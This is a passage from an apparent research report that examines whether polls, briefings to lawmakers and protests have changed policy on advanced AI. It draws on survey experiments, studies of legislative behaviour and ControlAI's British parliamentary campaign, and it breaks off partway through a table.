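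The gap between what participants said and what they did was larger still. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample signed it on Change.org. The survey's design explains some of this gap, because the polling company would not let the researchers show the link until the last screen. The much higher signing rate in Social Change Lab's trial also suggests that signing depends heavily on how a survey presents the petition. Even so, a campaign that counts promised signatures could overestimate its support many times over.

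When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, people who had read different statements no longer differed detectably in whether they wanted intervention or in which policies they preferred. If every group lost the same share of participants, the second survey had a margin of error of nearly five points for the difference between the pessimistic and control groups. It would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed a remaining effect of two points. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also happened between the two surveys, and both could have outweighed the effect of a short text about automation.

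Campaigns can repeat a message, which a single survey does not test, and they can supply facts rather than slogans. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which information had longer-lasting effects than a brief prompt. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers took orders from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, the experience had barely changed their views on AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology shifted opinion significantly.

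Campaigners sometimes report far larger changes from live events. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. But these people had chosen to attend, and most of the public would not start at 50%. The study had no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the event. The result shows that a long argument can change the views of an interested audience, at least briefly.

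### Concern with and without a prompt

Americans express a great deal of concern about AI when polled. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The following week, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

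Neither pollster campaigns on AI, which makes the figures more credible, but they are still weak evidence of the issue's salience. The people who called human control highly important could say the same about every other goal on the list, and most also wanted to limit environmental harm and grow the economy. The poll did not make them choose between these goals, as politicians have to.

Results are very different when polls make people choose between issues. In a poll for The Argument, an American magazine, only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

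When people name their priorities in their own words, AI competes with their other concerns. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), Americans could list up to five priorities for the government. About seven in ten mentioned an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care. The pattern was similar when Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. In its *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

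AI's importance to the public is rising from this low base. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American firm that works mainly for Democrats, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in January 2026, but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Campaigns may have contributed, but so may job cuts, data centres, the summer's security incidents and the resignation letter that went viral in September. Polls taken at one moment cannot separate these causes.

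### How wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 and published the wording of every question. In its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the question described it.

Support for a ban varied much more. The institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's:

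| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

A campaigner for a ban could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer it, and an opponent that 21% do, because support depended on the alternative offered. Similarly, 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres when the only alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety rules. Many voters seem to be choosing the less alarming of two options rather than expressing a settled view.

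The institute's highest figures came from statements that people were asked to agree or disagree with. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Such statements tend to get high agreement because they mention no drawbacks and some respondents agree with almost anything. The off-switch statement also did not specify how a switch would work or who would control it. Support for mandatory standards is more informative because it held up when respondents could choose no regulation or a ban instead, but it does not show that anyone would change their vote to get such standards.

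### Does policy follow opinion?

The best-known test of whether opinion changes policy covers American national policy in general. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific proposed policy change, and checked whether the government had made the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income) and recorded the positions of major interest groups.

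Gilens and Page found that average citizens' support for a policy change had no statistically detectable effect on its adoption once they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and interest groups. Changes that a narrow majority favoured were adopted about 30% of the time, and changes with 80% support about 43% of the time, but the affluent often wanted the same things. Gilens and Page therefore put all three groups into one statistical model, in which each coefficient gave the change in the probability of adoption as a group's support went from its lowest level to its highest. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 when modelled alone to 0.03 in the combined model, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

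Critics replied that the data could not support such a stark conclusion. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that this kind of model tends to underestimate average citizens' influence when the two groups' views are so similar. Peter Enns added that ordinary people can get most of the policies they want, even without independent influence, if richer people want them too.

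These replies make American government look more representative but are less encouraging for campaigners. If policy matches public opinion mainly because powerful groups happen to agree with the public, then persuading more of the public will not change policy by itself. Public support may not be enough to pass AI rules, because well-organised companies oppose many of them.

The sociologist Paul Burstein reached a more favourable view by reviewing published studies. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) found that opinion had affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect, and that the effect was larger on prominent issues. A companion review with April Linton found that parties, interest groups and movement organisations had affected policy no more than half the time. Because researchers mostly study prominent issues, Burstein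 later drew a random sample of proposals before Congress. He concluded that the public can get what it wants, but mainly on the few issues that attract its attention. On most proposals, advocates of any kind did so little that they hardly affected the outcome.

Burstein's results fit the argument of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that votes outweigh money only when an issue gets enough public attention. The essay attributes the survival of Britain's Online Safety Act to voters' concern about child safety. It also concedes that gun control in the United States is a serious counterexample. Years of loud public pressure produced no federal law that met the demand, because the opposition was organised and the issue deeply partisan. Public attention makes it riskier for politicians to ignore voters, but it cannot remove opponents who care just as much.

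### Do legislators know what voters think?

To follow public opinion, politicians have to know what it is. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether giving legislators this information changes how they vote. In 2008, when New Mexico's legislature met to decide what to do with a budget surplus, they surveyed more than 10,000 residents about a proposed tax rebate and sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the 70 members of the state House. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that members who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their district.

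Because assignment was random, this is some of the best evidence that public opinion can change how legislators vote. It also suggests an inexpensive tactic: telling legislators what voters want, which they often misjudge, as they do on disaster preparedness. But the experiment covered one new and simple question in one state, and few members had strong commitments on it. An AI bill that companies have lobbied against for months is a much harder test.

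In a later, larger experiment, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look up their constituents' views on an online dashboard. They reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* that only 11% did so, and that those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents afterwards. The New Mexico letters may have worked better because they concerned a vote that members were about to cast, while the dashboard offered general information that nobody had asked for. It would therefore be sensible for campaigners to send local figures about a specific bill shortly before the vote.

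### What Congress picked up from the public on AI

Only one of these studies concerns AI directly. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 messages from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He sorted them with text analysis by whether they discussed AI in terms of economic innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. He then tested which group's attention to each subject tended to rise first.

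One of his methods, vector autoregression, forecasts several series together from their past values. A simplified version for Congress, with a single time step, looks like this:

Cₜ = a·Cₜ₋₁ + b·Pₜ₋₁ + c·Nₜ₋₁ + error

C, P and N stand for the attention of Congress, the public and the news media. If b is clearly above zero, the public leads Congress, in the sense that past public discussion helps predict what Congress will discuss next, even after allowing for Congress's own habits and the news.

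Schiff found that the public led Congress on AI in general, and that this was the strongest relationship among the three groups. But when he separated the subjects, this held only for economic innovation. Public discussion of ethics, which included safety as well as bias and human rights, did not predict what Congress would say about it. He had thought the opposite result likely, because governments and companies so often say the public should have a special role in AI ethics.

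Ethics came up in 28% of AI messages from members of Congress, compared with about 5% of the public's. Members evidently got the subject from somewhere other than the public, perhaps from experts, advocacy groups or their own staff, which is mildly encouraging for inside strategies. But Congress posted fewer than three messages a week about AI ethics, so the study could have missed a modest influence. Congress posted just as few about innovation, but the public posted almost four times as many messages about innovation as about ethics, which may have given a clearer signal.

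Schiff warns that his methods can only suggest causes, since a product launch could prompt the public to post first and a senator to post later. Including newspaper coverage reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. His data also end three years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field discussed the risks of advanced AI. Twitter messages show only attention and stated positions, which are the earliest stages of change, and he did not test whether any budget or law followed.

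### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how much of a campaign's effect can be lost between its message and a law. Suppose a campaign warns voters about AI to win a law on safety testing. The first column of figures is for an issue that few people think about, and the second is for one that has become salient.

| Step | Low salience | High salience | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
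| Rise in support among people who get the message | 6.7 points | 6.7 points | Battiston and colleagues, for a pessimistic message |
| Share of voters who get it | 20% | 60% | Assumption |
| Share of the rise that lasts until the decision | 50% | 50% | Assumption, probably generous |
| Rise in the chance of adoption for each point of support | 0.43 points | 1.3 points | Gilens and Page's raw figures, tripled by assumption for high salience |
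| Rise in the chance of adoption | 0.3 points | 2.6 points | Product of the four rows above |

The figure of 0.43 comes from the difference between narrow majorities, which got their way 30% of the time, and majorities of 80%, which did so 43% of the time:

(43 − 30) ÷ (80 − 50) ≈ 0.43

This assumes that a narrow majority means 50%, that the relationship is a straight line, that support causes adoption, and that an AI law resembles the average proposal of the 1980s and 1990s. The causal assumption is the most doubtful. If Gilens and Page's full model is right, the figure is close to zero for an issue of average salience, and so is the campaign's effect.

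Under the more generous assumptions, the campaign would change the outcome about once in 350 attempts if salience stayed low and about once in 38 if it rose. The second figure is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much salience multiplies the effect of support on AI policy. Even a small chance of changing the outcome can justify a cheap campaign if the law is important.

The calculation also leaves out the support that already exists. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78% of voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, so a campaign that wins over another 1% of the country adds very little. It would probably gain more by getting some existing supporters to raise the issue with their representatives before a vote.

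## Do briefings and expert information change what lawmakers do?

Private briefings take an argument directly to lawmakers instead of going through voters. Researchers can test briefings in randomized experiments much more easily than protests or books, because campaigners can brief some lawmakers and leave others out. Getting lawmakers' attention was fairly easy in these experiments, but whether lawmakers changed their positions depended heavily on who briefed them.

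### Emails to 7,300 offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment about AI itself. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied whether the emails emphasised technological competition or ethics, which made six versions in all.

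Every email invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories worked as well as expertise. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about the economy in both parties.

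Both figures are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. If 5% did, for example, expert information raised the share to 6.4% and stories raised it to 6.7%, or 14 to 17 more offices per thousand. If 20% did, the gain was four times as large. Either gain would be worthwhile because emails cost almost nothing.

However, a click shows only attention, the first stage of change. It may mean that an aide spent two minutes on a fact sheet, and the researchers did not measure bills, votes or budgets. Legislatures with plenty of staff and resources responded most to the emails, though they probably need outside information least. Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were also more likely to engage, which is more useful for campaigners.

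### The same facts from a staffer and a lobbyist

American legislators can cosponsor a bill by publicly adding their names to it, a stated position that researchers can count. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used field experiments to test whether policy research makes legislators more likely to cosponsor. In one, a staffer in a southern state legislature briefed randomly chosen members on research about bills concerning military veterans. The briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

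Zelizer found that information usually increases support for a bill because it makes legislators less uncertain about it. Information had the most influence on bills that members were already inclined to favour. Legislators also took cues from close colleagues, and a cue and a briefing together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. A campaign could therefore gain more from briefing several members who trust one another than from briefing the same number of members who don't know one another.

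In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) then tested whether outsiders could do what the staffer had done. In the first of four experiments, they returned to the southern legislature and gave the same research on 16 veterans' bills to a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus and to an advocate. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned there and had strong relationships with members. Each briefed randomly assigned legislators in person. The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators, and the staffer met 25 of 29.

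Legislators briefed by the staffer were more than 10 percentage points more likely to support a bill than those in the control group. But the staffer had, by chance, been assigned a different mix of bills, and the estimate fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for this. At that rate, briefing every member of a 99-seat chamber would add about four cosponsors. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect.

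The other three experiments took place in a north-eastern state with a highly professional legislature. A private college's lobbyist asked about 200 legislators to tweet their support for two education programmes, and also sent a random selection of them a one-page research report. He repeated this the following year, by post as well as email. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association emailed legislators about student aid but did not contact a control group. None of these efforts had a significant effect, and in the last experiment no legislator in either group tweeted about the programme.

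The three email experiments are a fairly weak test because legislators can easily ignore an email, although some replied. The advocate's meetings are more informative, but only 24 legislators were assigned to him, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. Camp and colleagues think the staffer succeeded because legislators trust a nonpartisan colleague more than an outside advocate, even a well-liked one.

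Their results match most of the earlier research they cite. In one experiment, a phone call from an interest group did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have. In another, lobbying legislators' aides worked only when lobbyists took the aides to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol.

All four experiments involved bills that were already drafted, and the lobbyists supplied facts rather than campaign donations or polls. The results therefore provide little evidence about lobbyists who help write a bill or spend years building a relationship with a minister. They do support placing trained specialists inside government, provided that colleagues see them as neutral. A staffer known as an activist might have no more influence than the advocate did.

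### ControlAI's 125 signatures

The best-documented briefing campaign on advanced AI is British, and it had no control group. ControlAI began approaching lawmakers in December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement, according to lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees over this period, about three of whom worked on the British Parliament.

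ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the lawmakers who had not already supported the campaign signed after meeting its staff. Signatories agreed that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Emails from the public led to perhaps 5 to 10 more signatures.

ControlAI's conversion rate of 48.5% can't be compared directly with the much smaller effects found in the American experiments. It covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and many of them were probably already curious or worried about AI. Camp and colleagues measured how much more often briefed legislators supported a bill than unbriefed ones. The equivalent for ControlAI would be the difference in support between lawmakers it approached and similar lawmakers it did not.

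ControlAI's campaign probably accounts for nearly all of the 125 signatures. ControlAI wrote the statement, and when it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. It is much harder to say what the 125 signatories would have believed or done about AI without the campaign, especially after the security incidents of summer 2026.

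Part of the request was already Labour policy. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the party's manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour made that promise before ControlAI's outreach began, and MPs who signed the statement were asking Britain to keep it. A Labour MP could therefore sign without departing from party policy on regulation, although accepting that AI might cause human extinction was a bigger step.

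ControlAI could measure its effect by choosing at random whom to approach first. Suppose it had approached 700 randomly chosen lawmakers and made another 700 wait, and a quarter of those it approached had agreed to meet. If a meeting raised the chance that a lawmaker would bring up AI risk in a debate from 3% to 15%, the share of the whole approached group doing so would be

(0.75 × 3%) + (0.25 × 15%) = 6%

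compared with 3% among the 700 still waiting. With groups of that size, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. A trial like this would cost little beyond some delay, and it would measure what lawmakers do without a campaigner in the room.

### How it compares with other British campaigns

lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts its speed of recruitment at or near the top. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the opportunity to comment on a draft. The authors disclosed all this and published their figures, which makes it possible to check the conclusion.

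The assessment covers eight campaigns chosen for variety, so some are hard to compare with ControlAI. A Greenpeace campaign collected pledges from 223,737 voters, not lawmakers, and a Palestinian solidarity campaign recruited 1,152 local councillors in two months. Results UK, an advocacy charity, counts members of parliamentary groups that it has supported for 40 years. The table below covers three campaigns that, like ControlAI, asked national politicians to back a specific demand. Its yearly rates are the assessment's totals divided by each campaign's length.

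| Campaign | Request | Lawmakers recruited a year | MPs recruited a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on superintelligence | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | Support a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited lawmakers about twice as fast as Zero Hour, which is probably its closest equivalent, according to the assessment. But this lead disappears when only MPs are counted, because ControlAI's total includes many peers and members of devolved legislatures. Zero Hour also had only one or two parliamentary staff, although it benefited from 75,000 registered supporters and an issue that Parliament already accepted. The People's Pledge, which had wealthy and well-connected organisers, recruited MPs more than twice as fast as either.

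Keeping pace with Zero Hour was still impressive for three people working on a subject many politicians had never considered. The assessment goes further and rates more funding for ControlAI's outreach among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. Recruitment figures cannot support that claim without evidence of how signatures affect laws, and that effect varied greatly across the comparison campaigns.

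The Big Ask, a campaign Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005, is the most encouraging example. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed the motion, and the government announced a climate bill only 18 months after the launch. It became law in 2008. But signatures have value only while the MPs who gave them hold office and care about the subject. The number of MPs in the Conservative Environment Network fell from a peak of more than 130 to 49 after the 2024 election.

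One critic, arguing online with ControlAI's defenders, similarly wanted to see many signatories make AI takeover one of their core issues, and considered meetings and signatures poor evidence of that. The critic also gave little weight to two debates in the House of Lords, because the Lords has limited power and debates five to ten subjects every working day. The critic thought it an open question whether campaigning for better testing, or for more money for Britain's AI Security Institute, would have achieved more.

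ControlAI's defenders replied that policy experts had told them politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and that those experts were wrong. The director of CeSIA, a French group that does similar work, found ControlAI's record impressive. The signatures are good evidence for the narrower claim that politicians will listen, since more than a hundred of them, from several parties, signed a warning that many advocates had thought too extreme to mention.

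### From debates to a "kill switch"

Signatories had begun to act before the count reached 125. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, according to the parliamentary transcript republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026). He quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warning about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

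Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked ControlAI during the second debate. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she calls two debates within a month a sign of growing concern. The debates also reflect good organisation, since peers whom ControlAI supported had asked for time to speak. The campaign almost certainly increased Parliament's attention to the subject. But short debates like these end without a vote, and a minister can answer them without changing any plan.

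In March the campaign tried to change the law by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill already before Parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with the group's input. Known as NC12, it would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, a power Computer Weekly called a "kill switch". Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it.

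For a situation to count as an emergency, an AI system had to have caused or contributed to a breach or failure of an important network, according to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). lgonza adds that the situation also had to threaten large-scale disruption of infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Ministers would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could have contained the first legal definition of superintelligence.

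The choice of bill was shrewd, because a government bill, unlike a private member's bill, has parliamentary time reserved for it, so an amendment to one has a chance of becoming law. But the Commons had not considered NC12 by early June. On 16 June MPs debated the bill's remaining stages and voted on three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They rejected one, on reducing reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77.

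The bill then went to the Lords, almost certainly without the kill switch. In October ministers were still considering how the bill could protect against a loss of control over AI, which would be odd if MPs had already given them the power to shut such systems down.

### The superintelligence bill

ControlAI had meanwhile written a bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists three main aims: to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict the technologies that might lead to it, and begin negotiations on an international agreement. In July, Sobel argued for a ban and wanted AI safety to be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

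Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP (one who is not a minister or party spokesperson) to make a short speech for a new law. The procedure attracts publicity but does not guarantee further debate. Shortly afterwards, an Anthropic researcher's resignation made superintelligence a national news story. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that American lawmakers had also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

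The letter to Andy Burnham followed three days later. Stan reported that its more than 70 signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. These names may matter more than the total, because it is harder for a government to dismiss people who have run departments. The letter asked Burnham to support the ban and to use the G20 presidency to build a coalition for an international agreement.

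The government rejected the ban but did not rule out regulation. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a committee chair that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He was much more definite shortly afterwards at the Labour Party conference, where he suggested that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence.

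Narayan's two reasons, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), were that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on copyrighted material without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but usually not a criminal prosecution. A company could also buy licences or use its own data. Copyright therefore makes training in Britain more expensive without forbidding it, and it doesn't restrict a model that a company trains abroad and runs in Britain.

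Narayan's point about data centres is stronger, but it supports either side. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a domestic ban would prevent very little, but Britain would also give up very little by adopting one. ControlAI wants the ban mainly as a first step towards an international agreement. The underlying disagreement is about whether a British ban would influence the United States and China, and neither side can show that it is right.

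Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Bills like this one are debated after other private members' bills on a few Fridays a year, and if time runs out, a single MP's objection can stop them. By the end of November, there was no sign that the bill had advanced or that the government had changed its mind.

MPs did get more time to discuss advanced AI. Mansfield (2026) reported that Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would lead a Commons debate on restricting it on 26 October. The debate apparently did not take place that day, because Davies (2026) gave the date as 19 November and described it as the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. MPs had debated AI safety in December 2025, but in Westminster Hall, a secondary venue where they cannot vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lake planned to call for binding rules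 and for British leadership at the G20.

### What the government did instead

The government refused the ban but was developing its own measures. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He also extended a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software, after pilots found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments. He said ministers were considering how to strengthen the cyber security bill against "loss of control risks", for example by having organisations report near misses.

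A week later the government proposed an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much broader government clause, which would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The two reports probably concern the same proposal. By 24 November the bill was back in the Commons, where MPs voted on whether to reject one of the Lords' amendments (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

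If the government's clause becomes law, it will be a binding rule, the fourth stage of change, and campaigners will be able to claim some credit. Sobel and his colleagues had tried to add AI powers to the same bill seven months earlier, so ministers and officials had already had to consider the idea. But the government chose to inspect and test AI systems rather than take the power to shut them down, and the summer's security incidents gave it a strong reason to act even without the campaign. ControlAI was also not the only group asking for legislation. *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026) reported that Parliament's joint committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI bill in September. Without the drafts and minutes, we can't tell whether NC12 contributed to the government's clause.

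On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must stay in control of AI and set out four principles: control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. He attributed this intervention to the AI Security Institute, conversations with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and other leaders, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He read from a letter in which the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

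ControlAI had made much the same warning for two years. In the American experiments, too, the same facts had more effect when they came from a trusted insider. Burnham may have had reasons to credit official advice rather than a campaign whose bill he had refused, so his account is not conclusive. He has also moved towards one of the campaign's requests by promising at the Labour conference to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a global code. However, that code is meant partly to capture AI's benefits and falls far short of a treaty against superintelligence.

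### How much access do AI companies have?

Burnham's conversations with AI companies are part of a much larger pattern. Using official disclosures from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI-related subjects between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, while ControlAI had about one meeting. Ministers at the science and technology department alone held 314 of the industry meetings, about five a week, and industry outnumbered other voices there 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

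Comparing 530 meetings with one exaggerates the imbalance because it sets a whole industry against a single small organisation. More than 50 organisations shared the 530 meetings, an average of at most about ten each. ControlAI also concentrated on backbench MPs and peers, holding more than 160 meetings with them, while companies concentrated on ministers. The count leaves out any meetings companies had with MPs.

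Ministers meet technology companies to discuss investment, public services and data centres, so a meeting about AI may not concern safety. A government that wants economic growth would hold many of these meetings even if no company opposed regulation. Some AI companies also ask for rules. Burnham told the committee that people in the industry had said intervention was needed.

Even so, the ratio of 8.7 to 1 is harder to dismiss, because it compares both sides' meetings within one department. It suggests that ministers hear far more often from companies with products to sell than from anyone else. The American experiments give some reason to doubt that facts from lobbyists change many minds, but a company that meets ministers every few weeks can also learn about a proposal before the public does, suggest changes to a draft and warn that it may invest elsewhere.

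## Have protest movements changed plans for a technology?

Groups that can't get regular meetings with ministers often protest instead. The effect of protest is hard to measure because the anger that brings people onto the streets may also change votes and laws by itself. Researchers have found some ways around this problem for protest in general, but the evidence on technology comes from a handful of well-known cases, and in most of them the outcome has several plausible causes.

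### Rain on Tax Day

On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the first nationwide rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and federal spending. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used the weather to separate the effect of the rallies from the effect of the opinions behind them. They compared counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day with counties that stayed dry, after adjusting for demographics, earlier election results and how often it rained there in April.

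Dry weather roughly doubled the size of local rallies a year later and raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections by 1.55 percentage points. If the weather affected votes only through attendance, each additional protester brought about 12 more Republican votes, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 21. Sitting members of Congress from dry districts also voted more conservatively in 2010, by about one vote out of the 24 that a conservative group scored.

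Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered mostly because people met there and went on to organise together. They doubt that bigger crowds worked mainly by showing politicians what voters wanted, because rain made crowd sizes differ between places where opinion was similar, and the effect on Congress did not fade as members got better information.

Some of the results need caution. Dry weather seemed to make Democratic members 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire, which is hard to believe when only 4.7% of them retired overall. Mellon (2025) also raises a general objection to using weather in this way. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon lists 194 other ways weather might affect outcomes and, after reviewing 289 studies, warns that these are often strong enough to overturn published findings.

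The Tea Party study withstands this objection better than most. When the researchers replaced rainfall on the day of the rallies with rainfall from other April days between 1980 and 2008, none produced a combined effect as large. But newspapers published fewer stories about the movement where it rained. If the coverage won votes by itself, the rallies still mattered, but the estimate of 12 votes per protester is too high.

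### Peaceful and violent protest

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties further away. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote by about 1.6 points, while protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

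Wasow also used rainfall to study the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. The estimated loss was 5.6 to 7.9 points with this method, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 points in simpler comparisons of the same events. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos warns against applying these results to the present, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

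The Tea Party and the civil rights movement are among the most successful American movements, so they are a poor guide to what an average protest achieves. For a better guide, Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, used a database of nearly all American protests from 2017 to 2022 to identify 14 waves, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the environment. The waves set off a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on policy views, voting or legislation. The Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd were the exception. They increased support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues.

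### What persuades officials

Politicians usually see protests on the news, so researchers can test their reactions with fictional news reports. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers, one-minute reports about a march for a fairer asylum procedure. The 32 versions of the report varied five features of the march. It had either about 500 or more than 5,000 participants, who agreed or disagreed about their demands, stayed calm or broke shop windows, and had or had not planned another march. The fifth feature, the diversity of the crowd, made no difference. Each politician watched two opposite versions and rated their own reactions from 0 to 10.

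| Feature of the march | How important the issue seemed | Agreement with the marchers | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
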